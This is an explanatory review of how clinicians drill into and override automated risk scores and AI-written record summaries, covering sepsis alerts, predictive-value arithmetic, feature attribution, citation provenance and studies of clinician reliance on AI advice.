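# Human override and drill-down of automated risk scores in clinical decision support

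## Risk scores, flags and the two ways to question them

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information, warnings or recommendations about a particular patient. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) traces it to the 1970s and divides it into two types. Knowledge-based systems apply rules that people have written, such as "if the patient takes drug A and the doctor orders drug B, show a warning". The other type uses machine learning or other statistical methods to find patterns in past records and applies them to the patient. Either type can reduce a long record to a risk score, a number estimating how likely the patient is to have or develop a condition, or to a label such as "high risk" or "possible sepsis".

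A clinician who sees only the score or the label has little to judge it by. Drill-down shows the factors, measured values and original records behind the summary. Override lets the clinician record a decision to change, cancel or not follow the label.

Much of the research concerns sepsis, in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. Sepsis is easy to miss because signs such as fever and a fast heart rate occur in many other conditions. Each hour of delayed treatment can reduce survival by 8%, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*.

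### From the record to the flag

In an invented example, a patient had bowel surgery two days ago. A nurse enters a pulse of 112, a breathing rate of 24 and a temperature of 38.3 °C. The laboratory returns a white-cell count, and the surgeon types a note. The record now holds numbers, codes and free text, and the software collects the ones its model uses.

The simplest models are early warning scores such as the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) describes as threshold-based rules on vital signs. Each vital sign adds points according to how far it is from normal. This patient gets two points for the pulse, two for the breathing rate and one for the temperature. If everything else is normal, the total is five, the level at which staff should arrange an urgent review. The score doesn't use the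 surgeon's note, and anyone can redo the sum on paper.

A machine-learning model takes its weights from past patients. One early example, TREWScore, predicted septic shock, the most dangerous stage of sepsis, hours before onset. Its inputs included heart rate, breathing rate and white-cell count, and its developers fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, as *Machine learning and artificial intelligence*, a review of uses in healthcare epidemiology, recounts. A Cox model has the form

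rate of the event = baseline rate × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

where each x is an input and each b is a weight that the fitting procedure estimates. With an invented weight of 0.02 per heartbeat, a pulse 20 beats higher multiplies the rate by exp(0.4), or about 1.5. A clinician could still follow that arithmetic, given the weights. Later models combine far more inputs in ways that nobody can check by hand.

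In the last step, the software compares the score with a threshold and raises a flag if the score is above it. A flag is a visible warning, and it becomes an alert when the software sends it to someone. Products differ in how much of the score they show. Bayesian Health's Sepsis Flagging Device uses 115 inputs, including laboratory results, vital signs, medications and consult orders, according to the clearance summary published by the US medical device regulator (FDA, 2026). The device outputs a single flag, "Sepsis Risk High", with a summary of factors that may have contributed. A single flag looks the same whether the patient's score is just above the threshold or far above it. An older product, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, uses up to 22 inputs and shows both a score and one of four risk categories.

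### One ward, 64 flags

Suppose a hospital runs such software on 1,000 patients, of whom 20 deteriorate. The software flags 64 patients, and 16 of those flags are correct.

| | Deteriorates | Does not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 16 | 48 | 64 |
| No flag | 4 | 932 | 936 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients whom the software flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are actually deteriorating, here 16 of 64, or 25%. A vendor can truthfully advertise the 80% even though three in four of the flags that nurses answer on the same ward are wrong.

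Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. In a sicker population, where 200 of 1,000 patients deteriorate, the software would flag 160 patients correctly and about 39 wrongly if its sensitivity and its false-alarm rate among stable patients stayed the same. About four in five flags would then be right. A positive predictive value measured in one unit may therefore mean little in another. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the four patients missed in the earlier example, but would also produce more false flags.

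Real figures can be worse than the invented ones. In the validation study behind the FDA clearance, Bayesian Health's device ran on 7,732 hospital encounters, about 3% of them septic. It flagged 185 of the 233 septic encounters within 24 hours of onset, a sensitivity of 79.4%. Of its 1,895 flags, 221 (11.7%) were correct. One patient could set off several flags, and counting each encounter once gives a higher share of correct flags, but still no more than about one in five. The company had aimed for a sensitivity with a 95% confidence interval entirely above 80%. The interval ran from 74.2% to 84.6%, which missed that target, but the FDA cleared the device based on its overall performance.

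With numbers like these, somebody has to check the flags and reject most of them, but rejecting flags doesn't by itself show skill. On the invented ward, a clinician who dismissed every flag unread would be right three times in four, but would also dismiss all 16 patients who needed help. A clinician who is worried about one of the four patients without a flag has nothing to dismiss, and so needs a way to raise the label as well as lower it.

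### Asking why and saying no

Drill-down shows a doctor why a patient is flagged and leaves the record unchanged. Override lets the doctor change the score or flag, or at least record a disagreement with it. A hospital can provide one without the other. If it provides only drill-down, a doctor can discover that a flag is based on a mistyped temperature but be unable to cancel it. A doctor who has only override can cancel that flag in one click without seeing the temperature.

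Systems also differ in what an override changes. Suppose the software has flagged possible sepsis in the surgical patient. The surgeon opens the list of factors and finds a fast pulse, fast breathing and a raised white-cell count. She knows that the patient is in pain and has had steroids, which raise the white-cell count by themselves, and she decides that this is not sepsis. She might clear the flag, which removes the warning but leaves the score and label in place. She might change the label, so that colleagues who open the chart see her judgement instead of the software's. Some systems could let her raise the threshold for this patient only, which would spare staff repeated warnings but might delay a correct one if an infection set in later. Or she might leave the flag, label and threshold alone and simply not order antibiotics. That decision also counts as an override if she records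 it; otherwise, the record shows an unanswered flag.

The choice matters because overriding the treatment decision leaves the cause of the warning in place. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) studied a hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, where the ordering software halts a prescription that conflicts with the patient's allergy list. The prescriber can agree, or override the alert and pick a reason. In 2023 the software issued 101,492 such alerts for 9,111 patients, about 11 per patient. In 52% of the alerts, the patient had already received the same drug after the allergy was listed. The allergy entry had stayed on the list, so the next order set off the warning again.

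### From the broken leg to the language model

The case for letting people depart from a statistical prediction is older than hospital software. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared clinicians' judgement with simple formulas. About 20 comparative studies existed by then, and in every one the formula did at least as well as the clinicians. But Meehl allowed an exception. If a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and somebody then learns that he has just broken his leg, any sensible person would drop the formula's prediction.

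The example works because the broken leg is a plain fact, almost decides the outcome and is too rare for the formula to include. Meehl thought such cases should be rare. Clinicians today say something similar about what they learn at the bedside. In *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who used a sepsis monitor. One emergency physician said the system "can't help you with what it can't see".

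Drill-down also helps clinicians apply the exception, because they must know whether the model has already used a fact to tell whether it is a broken leg. If the surgeon's software already takes steroids into account and she lowers her estimate because of them, she counts them twice.

Hospitals first encountered override on a large scale with drug warnings, which appear when a prescriber orders something that may interact with another medicine or provoke an allergy. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. The trade outlet McKnight's reported on a study of nearly 3,000 doctors in three US states who overrode more than 90% of some 235,000 interaction alerts over nine months of 2006. Override rates have not obviously fallen since then. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug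 Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that 92.2% of 7,098 alerts at a Saudi hospital in 2020 were overridden, and the Birmingham hospital had an override rate of 98.9% for allergy alerts.

It is much harder to say how many of these overrides were mistakes. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined interaction alerts in US primary care between 2009 and 2011, after the practices had screened out many unimportant warnings. Prescribers accepted 40% of the alerts. Reviewers judged 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode most often and found 68.2% appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to dangers such as severe falls in blood pressure and serotonin syndrome, a toxic drug reaction. Across the 23 studies in the systematic review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, the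 share of interaction overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. This wide range reflects differences between alert systems, and between standards of appropriateness, as much as differences between prescribers.

The reasons prescribers enter often don't explain why they overrode an alert. In a 2007 study summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug–drug interaction alerts* (2011), 53% of prescribers gave no clinical justification. At the Birmingham hospital, the most common reason, given for 42.8% of overrides, was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", although the warnings were about allergies. Doctors there told Masud and colleagues informally that they often expected the alert and picked a meaningless reason. This habit is part of alert fatigue, in which people who have seen too many irrelevant warnings dismiss the important ones too.

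The hospital that Henry and colleagues studied had used a sepsis alert that popped up whenever a patient met two criteria for inflammation and one for organ dysfunction. One doctor called it "irritating" because it kept prompting for another lactate test even after a clinician had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning sepsis monitor, replaced that alert and lets clinicians confirm, dismiss or pause each flag. TREWS was running at five Johns Hopkins hospitals by 2019. Bayesian Health's device is part of the same platform, according to Medical Device Network.

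Machine learning alone did not solve the problem of unwanted warnings. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, an October 2026 comment, describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which many health systems adopted from their records vendor. The model scored 87% on a measure of how well it picked out high-risk patients, but 53% when evaluators used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. It had largely learned to detect when clinicians already suspected sepsis. In 2023, staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of the model's alerts. A doctor who could see that a high score was based on her own test orders would have had good reason to discount it, because it added little to what she already believed.

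Some hospitals have since reduced the steps between a flag and action. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of an alert that automatically summoned the rapid response team, the staff who attend patients in sudden decline. The alert's introduction was associated with more team activations and fewer inpatient deaths, though an association cannot show that the automatic calls saved lives. Such an alert sends the team before a clinician can question the flag, so any disagreement has to wait until the team reaches the patient.

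Other developers use the free text that earlier scores left out. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* combines vital signs and laboratory values with clinical notes, which it processes with ClinicalBERT, a language model trained on medical text. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* reports on COMPOSER-LLM, which its developers deployed on a cloud platform and evaluated prospectively, when a patient's notes might still be incomplete. A conventional model first computes a sepsis score. A large language model reviews the notes only if that score falls in an uncertain band near the threshold, and it weighs signs of sepsis against conditions that mimic it. This step reduces false alarms, but a flag may now depend on a sentence in a note, so a clinician who wants to check the flag has to be able to find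 that sentence.

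## How a score is linked back to the patient's record

Suppose the laboratory has now returned a lactate of 3.8 mmol/L for the surgical patient. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, and a raised level is a warning sign of sepsis. The software calculates a risk score of 0.62 and flags the patient. The surgeon wants to trace the score to the factors behind it, then to the dated measurements, and finally to the entries in the record. She can do that only if the software stored the right details when it calculated the score.

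### What the software has to store

The times and values in this table are invented.

| Level | What the surgeon sees | What the software must store |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Risk 0.62, flagged at 14:10 | Patient identifier, time of the calculation, model version, threshold |
| Factors | Lactate, heart rate, temperature | The exact inputs the model received and the method that ranked them |
| Dated values | Lactate 3.8 mmol/L, sample taken at 09:30 | Unit, time of the sample, time of the result, whether the value was measured or filled in |
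| Original entry | The laboratory report | Identifier and version of the entry and, for a note, the position of the passage |

The model version matters because the same score can mean different things in different versions. DIASENTINEL screens patients at a hospital in Taiwan for their one-year risk of type 2 diabetes. Shueh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DIASENTINEL*, report that the model's raw output averaged 0.213 in a group where only about 6% of patients developed the disease, and that they rescaled it to average 0.060. A score of 0.2 is about average on the raw scale but more than three times the average on the new one, so anyone who looks up an old score needs to know which scale it uses.

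Times matter because records change. If the laboratory corrects the lactate to 1.8 at 15:00 and the software shows only current values, the surgeon will find a normal lactate listed as the main reason for the flag. If the software shows only a saved copy of its inputs, she'll see 3.8 and won't see the correction. She needs both the value the model used and a link to the current entry.

DIASENTINEL saves each risk score during a batch run and reuses it on the dashboard, in the patient's report and in its automatic checks, which keeps the three consistent. It fetches the underlying records separately, so a result that arrives after the batch run could appear on the page beside a score that doesn't yet reflect it. The dashboard does report whether the latest run found new laboratory data.

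### How TREWS picks the important factors

The step from score to factors is the hardest, because a machine-learning model doesn't come with a list of reasons. TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis monitor, uses feature attribution, an estimate of how much each input moved the score for one patient. As Henry and colleagues describe it, the method replaces one of the patient's values with the population mean, leaves the other inputs alone and recalculates the risk. The importance of input j is the size of the change:

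importance of j = | f(x) − f(x with xⱼ set to its mean) |

Here f is the model and x is the patient's full set of inputs. The calculation is repeated for each input, and the inputs with the largest changes get a star. For the surgical patient, the invented results are:

| Value replaced by the mean | New risk | Change from 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Heart rate | 0.50 | 0.12 |
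| Temperature | 0.58 | 0.04 |

The TREWS page listed the names and values of the measurements in the model and starred the most important ones, but gave no ranking or numbers for their importance. If the software stars the top two, the lactate and the heart rate get identical stars and the fever gets none, although the lactate changed the risk more than twice as much as the heart rate did.

One argument for hiding the numbers is that readers may be tempted to add them up. The three changes total 0.43, but the patient's risk would not necessarily be 0.19 if all three values were average. The model may add more risk for a high lactate and a fast pulse together than the sum of their separate effects. Finding the combined effect requires a fourth calculation, with all three values replaced at once.

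A star also doesn't show whether a value raises or lowers the predicted risk of sepsis. Suppose the patient's blood pressure is better than average, and replacing it with the mean would raise the risk from 0.62 to 0.77. That change of 0.15 is larger than the one for heart rate, so the blood pressure would get a star even though it lowers the predicted risk.

A missing star also doesn't mean that a value is normal. Some of the clinicians Henry and colleagues interviewed thought TREWS only checked whether measurements crossed set limits, as the hospital's older alert had done. A clinician who believed this could assume the unstarred temperature of 38.3 °C was within the limit, when it raised the risk slightly.

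### Correlated, missing and stale values

Replacing one input at a time works badly when two inputs carry the same information. Creatinine and urea are both waste products that build up in the blood when the kidneys fail. If the surgical patient has high levels of both, replacing either one alone might lower the risk only from 0.62 to 0.60, because the other still indicates kidney failure. Neither would get a star, even though replacing both might lower the risk to 0.41, a bigger drop than for the heart rate. Replacing only one also describes an unusual patient, whose kidneys are failing by one test and average by the other. The training data will contain few such patients, so the model's output for them is not very reliable.

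Missing values cause a different problem because many models need a number for every input, so developers fill the gaps. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) describe AICare, which predicts the risk of death for dialysis patients and of premature birth in multiple pregnancies. They fill gaps in its data with methods such as carrying the last observation forward or inserting the median.

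Either method of filling in a missing value can make a TREWS-style ranking misleading. If nobody has measured the patient's lactate and the software inserts a typical value, swapping that value for the mean barely changes the score. The lactate gets no star, and the surgeon may conclude that it is unremarkable when nobody has checked it. If the software carries an old result forward, the lactate can get a star even though it is no longer high. The 3.8 comes from a sample taken at 09:30, and by 14:10 the patient may have had fluids and a lactate close to normal. The star correctly shows that the model relied on the 3.8, but it can mislead the surgeon about the patient's current state. The surgeon can spot this only if the page shows when the sample was taken.

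DIASENTINEL partly addresses this by showing how complete each patient's data are. It gives one point for each of four measurements available: fasting glucose, body mass index, blood pressure and HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months. Three or four points count as high completeness, two as medium, and one or none as incomplete. The indicator shows when measurements are missing but not when they are out of date, since an old measurement earns the same point as a new one.

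### A true fact that may not be the reason

Attribution estimates which inputs influenced a model's score. Provenance is the recorded link between a displayed statement and the entry in the patient's record that it came from. The two are easy to confuse because both give the clinician a list of facts about the patient next to a score.

DIASENTINEL has strong provenance. When a clinician selects a patient, the page shows a written report and, below it, tables of recent visits, laboratory results and nursing assessments. The software fetches those tables by direct database query, and no language model touches them, so they match the database exactly. (They can still contain a mistyped temperature, if that is what the database holds.)

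The report's list of key risk factors is produced separately from the risk score. A fine-tuned language model estimates the score from the patient's data. A separate component then applies six fixed rules to the record, covering HbA1c, fasting glucose, body mass index, blood pressure, LDL cholesterol and a pattern of other blood fats. For a patient with an HbA1c of 6.1%, it correctly reports that the value is in the prediabetes range, and the clinician can find the result in the table below. But the rules don't test whether the HbA1c affected the score. The model also uses the patient's sex, which none of the rules covers, so sex could never appear on the list even if it strongly affected the score. If the clinician found that the HbA1c result belonged to someone else, she would know that the listed factor was wrong, but someone would have to correct the value and run the model again to find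 out whether the score would fall.

AICare gets its attributions from an attention mechanism inside the model, which assigns weights to the inputs as it combines them. The weights can change from visit to visit, so a creatinine result might have a small weight at first and a large one during a flare-up. These weights reflect how the model combined its inputs. Unlike the changes that TREWS measures, they don't show how far the risk would drop if a value were normal.

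In early interviews, clinicians rejected single risk scores because these didn't show how the disease was progressing, so the AICare screen plots the patient's risk across all visits. Hovering over a visit shows the exact risk and the values of the main factors on that date, and the size of each marker shows the factor's importance. A searchable list beside the graph gives every input's value, unit and percentage importance. Clicking on albumin, a blood protein, draws its history over the risk curve, so a clinician can see whether the two moved together. Another view plots a chosen factor's values, importance and predicted risk across a sample of 100 patients, which helps show whether this patient is unusual.

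This gives a clinician much more information than stars do, particularly for a chronic illness in which the trend matters more than today's value. But two lines that move together can still mislead, because some other factor may have changed as albumin fell and done more to raise the risk. The drill-down also stops at the measured value and its history, so someone who doubts a result has to look for the laboratory report elsewhere in the record.

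### Citations in written summaries

Language models summarize a patient's record in sentences instead of numbers, and each sentence needs its own link to the record. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* (2025) compares three ways for a model to cite sentences from a hospital note. The model can insert citations while it writes, write the answer first and add them afterwards, or write only from a set of sentences chosen in advance. If it adds citations afterwards, it may cite a passage that resembles the claim without supporting it. Choosing the sentences first avoids this, but the answer can't include facts from outside the chosen set.

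Software can also match text by similarity. *LCDS* (Yuan, Rui and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to build a table that maps parts of a discharge summary to their source records, so that experts can review and correct the draft. Similar wording is a useful clue, but it doesn't reliably show that two passages mean the same thing, because phrases like "pneumonia" and "no sign of pneumonia" share words but have opposite meanings.

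The simplest failure is a citation to the wrong passage. DIASENTINEL's reports cite diabetes guidelines by section and page. The software copies those details from the passages it retrieves, which is meant to stop the language model from inventing references, but a genuine recommendation can still be given the wrong reference. Four rule-based checks therefore compare the report's risk score, laboratory values, trends and citations with the stored data. When Shueh and colleagues planted 12 errors in test reports, the checks caught all 12, and they raised no false alarms on 12 clean reports.

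Checking whether a passage supports a claim is harder. DIASENTINEL uses a language model for this, which caught 16 of 20 unsupported claims and passed all 20 supported ones. In three of the four misses, the model had answered "uncertain", which the software counts as a pass. This is an odd choice, because the panel of check results stays folded when every check passes, so the clinician gets no hint of the doubt. Shueh and colleagues built all the test cases by hand, so error rates in ordinary use could be quite different.

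A claim can also be wrong when it links to the right source. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries of simulated primary care electronic health* describes a summary in which a doctor increased a patient's diabetes medicine because of "worsening control". According to the record, the doctor raised the dose because the patient had tolerated the lower one, and nobody had yet repeated the HbA1c test. A link to the prescription would have confirmed the drug, date and dose, but only someone who checked the reason given in the entry would have found the mistake. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a summary changed a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, from "moderate" to "severe", an error that could influence a treatment decision.

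### Scout, a record-summary tool in daily use

The most detailed figures on a deployed tool with source links come from Scout, which Duke University's health system built and runs. A clinician types a request about one patient, such as "summarize this admission". A language model plans the search, helper programs collect laboratory results, medications and passages from notes, and the model writes an answer with a citation for each claim. Clicking a citation opens an "evidence card" with the data point or relevant passage. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users over 11 months.

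Scout saved time in a randomized trial even though its users were told to verify their work. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (2026), Gao, Balu and colleagues had 20 clinicians and other staff complete tasks such as preparing a case for a tumour board. Each person did five cases with Scout and five with the ordinary record system. The average time fell from 9.7 minutes to 6.0 with Scout, which should include at least some time spent checking. Senior physicians who didn't know which tool had been used scored the Scout results as no less accurate, complete or relevant, within a margin set in advance.

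The evidence on Scout's own accuracy is encouraging but thin. Gao and colleagues checked every claim by hand for five patients, and Yeh and colleagues report that the review covered 187 claims and found nothing fabricated. The true fabrication rate could still be as high as about 1.6% given that sample size, or higher if these five records were unusually easy. The outputs averaged about 37 claims per patient, so even a 1% rate would put a fabricated claim in roughly one summary out of three.

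Gao and colleagues also had another language model check the claims from 70 tasks. It flagged few errors, and in the subset checked by hand, the chart supported most of the claims it had flagged. The automatic check alone would therefore have overestimated the number of errors. It would also miss a true claim attached to the wrong card, because it compares each claim with the patient's chart rather than with the card Scout cites.

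Duke found two further problems during the rollout. In May 2026, developers discovered that a helper program could start to return evidence and then fail partway through a search, leaving Scout with no evidence when it came to write the answer. Scout checked for evidence only once, after the helper program's turn had ended, so in principle it could have written an unsupported answer. The developers moved the check to just before Scout writes the answer, so that it runs regardless of earlier failures. In April, clinicians testing a discharge-summary task had noticed that the model sometimes misread descriptions of doses and added them up incorrectly. The totals looked plausible, and only people who knew how doctors write such notes could spot the error. Each dose could have been cited correctly even when the total was wrong. Duke then required Scout to copy medication details word for word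 and barred it from calculating doses.

When such a defect is found, Duke can use Scout's logs to work out who may have received a faulty answer, because the logs record each task's user, patient, response and citations.

### Facts that never reach the summary

Citations can help a clinician catch statements that the record doesn't support (hallucinations), but they can't reveal omissions, because an omitted fact has no sentence to attach a citation to. Omissions also seem to be more common. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians noted 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations.

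Some omissions come from the search settings. Scout originally let users search a patient's whole history with one click. That search typically cost $1.51, compared with $0.13 for the last 30 days, and Duke replaced the option with a two-year window. Users can still enter earlier dates by hand. If they don't, the answer may miss a serious drug reaction from five years ago, unless a note within the window mentions it.

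OmitEHR looks for omissions in AI-written summaries by learning what doctors tend to include. Lin and colleagues used a language model to label each of the 2.9 million sentences in the notes from 5,000 hospital admissions by whether its content appeared in the clinician's summary. They then trained a smaller model to predict those labels. When OmitEHR checks a new summary, the smaller model picks the 100 sentences from the notes that a doctor would be most likely to include. A language model then checks which of these are missing from the summary and gives the clinician a list of them.

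Two clinicians reviewed the top ten candidates for each of 25 admissions. At least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 when a language model itself judged the importance of every sentence. OmitEHR took under 20 seconds and cost at most 13 cents per summary. Each suggestion is a sentence from the notes, so the clinician can open and read it.

I expect the method to be weakest where doctors habitually leave things out, since it learns what is important from their summaries. The labels are also rough, because the language model agreed only moderately with each of two clinicians, and clearly less than the clinicians agreed with each other. Almost half of the top ten suggestions were confirmed by neither reviewer, and these add to the amount of reading.

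### When the source is the patient's own words

For some software, the original entry is something the patient said or wrote. *Clinical Assistant for Remote Engagement Link (CARElink)* (Adjei, Tettey and colleagues, 2026) describes CARE-Link, a system developed in Ghana and Germany for women with diabetes in pregnancy. Patients send WhatsApp messages to a chatbot between appointments. Software scans the conversations for signs of an emergency and lists those patients in a "Priority Cases" panel on the clinician's dashboard. In one example, a woman nine months pregnant reports bleeding and dizziness after a fall.

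The clinician can open a page with details of each flagged case. During a visit, a sidebar summarises the patient's recent messages, and the clinician can copy or edit the text before it goes into the record. Patients can also send voice messages in English or Twi, a Ghanaian language, and the software transcribes them. The recording is then the original source, so a clinician who checks a flag against the text alone could miss a transcription error. Adjei and colleagues describe the software but don't test how many of its flags are right.

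*MIND* (Zou, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard of the same name for mental-health clinicians, designed to combine clinical notes, transcripts of therapy sessions, questionnaire scores and data from phones and wearable devices. The main page shows short "insight cards", for example one about a patient's earlier bedtime and shifting sleep pattern. A button on each card opens a panel with charts of the measurements and the full notes and transcripts, with the relevant passages highlighted.

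The links exist because MIND stores the evidence when it creates the card. MIND first runs statistical tests for changes since the last session, such as a rise in average sleep, and puts each finding into a template sentence. A language model also searches for extreme values and differences. In a later step, a language model combines the findings into an insight and lists the ones it used, and MIND stores the insight with those findings.

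The pair shows where an insight came from, but not how strong it is. When the tests find no significant change, MIND still prompts the language model to write an insight from up to six of the available findings. A clinician might then open a card, see real data behind it and give too much weight to ordinary variation. Language models also reword the findings and insights before they appear on screen, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that this can change the meaning. The charts are a useful safeguard against this because they show the underlying measurements.

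Sixteen clinicians tried MIND on simulated patients, and all preferred it to a dashboard that kept the same data in separate tabs. Their complaints were mostly about the amount of material linked to its cards. Two worried about the confidentiality of session transcripts, and one of them said that having a transcript in a medical record "makes me nervous". Another found transcripts too long to be useful in daily practice. A summary of a therapy session can leave out a remark about an affair or a crime, but if the card links to the full transcript, anyone who can open the card can read the remark.

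Two of the sixteen also complained about too much clicking, and others found the screen crowded. Mental-health clinicians who helped design MIND said they often have about five minutes to review a patient before a session. Henry and colleagues found that competing demands also left the doctors and nurses who used TREWS little time to explore which factors were important in the model.

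## What seeing the evidence does to clinicians' trust

A surgeon who opens the list of factors behind a sepsis flag and finds a lactate of 3.8 will probably trust the flag more. That added trust helps her patient only if the flag is right, and a wrong flag can also be based on a real lactate result. Seeing the evidence may change her opinion of the software, her decision, or both.

*Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Schwartz, George and colleagues, 2022) defines trust as a user's confidence in the software's recommendations and willingness to act on them. Trust in this sense is an opinion, whereas reliance is whether the clinician actually follows a recommendation. People sometimes rely on software without trusting it much. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone may follow wrong advice by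 mistake or to avoid responsibility for the decision. A clinician can also praise a tool in a questionnaire but ignore it on a busy night.

### How to measure good reliance

Over-reliance means following software when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Overall accuracy can hide both. If a doctor corrects ten mistakes because of a tool but also abandons five right answers, her score goes up by five, but five patients are worse off than if she had never looked at it.

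Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, use two rates that keep these effects apart:

adoption of correct advice = times the doctor switched to the right answer ÷ times she was wrong and the software was right

resistance to wrong advice = times the doctor kept her right answer ÷ times she was right and the software was wrong

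A doctor who always followed the software would score 100% on adoption and 0% on resistance, and one who never followed it would score the reverse. Ideally both rates would be 100%. Neither rate counts cases where the doctor and the software agreed from the start, since we can learn little from those about whose judgement she prefers.

### CORA and the convincing citation

Chanda and colleagues built CORA, which answers dermatology questions. It searches clinical guidelines and a textbook, gives the best passages to a language model, and shows the model's answer with the passages it cites. They tested it with 46 doctors from 21 countries, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions. The doctors first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and kept or changed their own answer.

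Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. The published counts imply this breakdown:

| Doctor's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Total | | 736 | 608 |

Doctors therefore adopted correct advice 110 of 171 times (64.3%) and resisted wrong advice 31 of 48 times (64.6%). In six of the 23 lost answers, the doctor had a right answer and changed it when given a second chance, even though CORA had agreed with it.

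The doctors would have done better by copying CORA every time, which would have given 644 right answers (87.5%). If they had kept all their own right answers and accepted all of CORA's correct suggestions, they would have reached 692 (94.0%). They missed 61 of those answers by not accepting correct suggestions (under-reliance) and 17 by following wrong advice. Chanda and colleagues consider giving up a right answer the more dangerous error. A wrong diagnosis is equally bad for the patient either way, but a hospital may find it harder to defend an error that its own software introduced.

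Both rates depended strongly on whether the doctor thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer:

| | A citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption of correct advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Doctors who found no support for a wrong answer almost always kept their own answer. Those who thought they saw support gave up their correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. A passage can seem to support a wrong answer when it covers the right subject but doesn't settle the question. For example, when asked for the best drug for a pregnant patient, CORA might name one that is unsafe in pregnancy. The passage it cites might correctly state that the drug works well for her disease but never mention pregnancy.

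The figures for resistance come from only 23 and 25 decisions, so the true rates could be quite different. With a supportive-looking citation, the 95% confidence interval runs from 17.2% to 52.6%. The doctors also decided for themselves whether a citation was supportive, after seeing CORA's answer. A doctor who already doubted her own answer may have been more likely both to find a passage supportive and to switch, in which case the citation didn't cause the switch. To settle this, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors a good citation, an irrelevant one or none.

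The gain in accuracy is also uncertain. Every doctor answered alone first and then with CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about each question twice. Chanda and colleagues used only questions for which CORA's search had found enough evidence, fewer than half of the original set.

CORA cites medical literature, whereas the surgeon's drill-down leads to a patient's record. A link to the record can settle some disputes, for example by showing that the laboratory has since corrected the lactate result. But if the lactate result is right and the patient doesn't have sepsis, a clinician who follows the link finds a true fact behind a wrong conclusion, much as with the passage about the drug. I expect drill-down to help much more when the data are wrong than when the score draws a wrong conclusion from correct data.

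### Earlier experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion or to miss what it did not flag. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a well-known randomised study in *JAMA* that tested whether explanations reduce this bias in medicine. Malcom and Smith describe the study for the university in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

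The study had 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions. A model rated whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which coloured the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used. The clinicians' accuracy without the model was about 73%. A reasonably accurate model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without the heatmap and by 4.4 points with it.

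The researchers had also deliberately trained some models to be biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The biased models reduced clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and heatmaps didn't prevent this, even when they highlighted something unrelated to pneumonia, such as low bone density. To benefit from such a heatmap, a clinician has to notice that the highlighted area is bone, realise that bone density is irrelevant to the diagnosis, and discount the model's rating. That may be harder than reading the X-ray without the model.

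Because the study randomly assigned who saw a heatmap, it could separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. Many impressive results don't allow this separation. For example, *A Multidisciplinary AI Board for Multimodal Dementia Characterization and Risk Assessment* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a dashboard with evidence the doctor can inspect raised accuracy in estimating dementia risk by 17.5 points, but that figure alone doesn't show how much the evidence contributed beyond the risk estimate.

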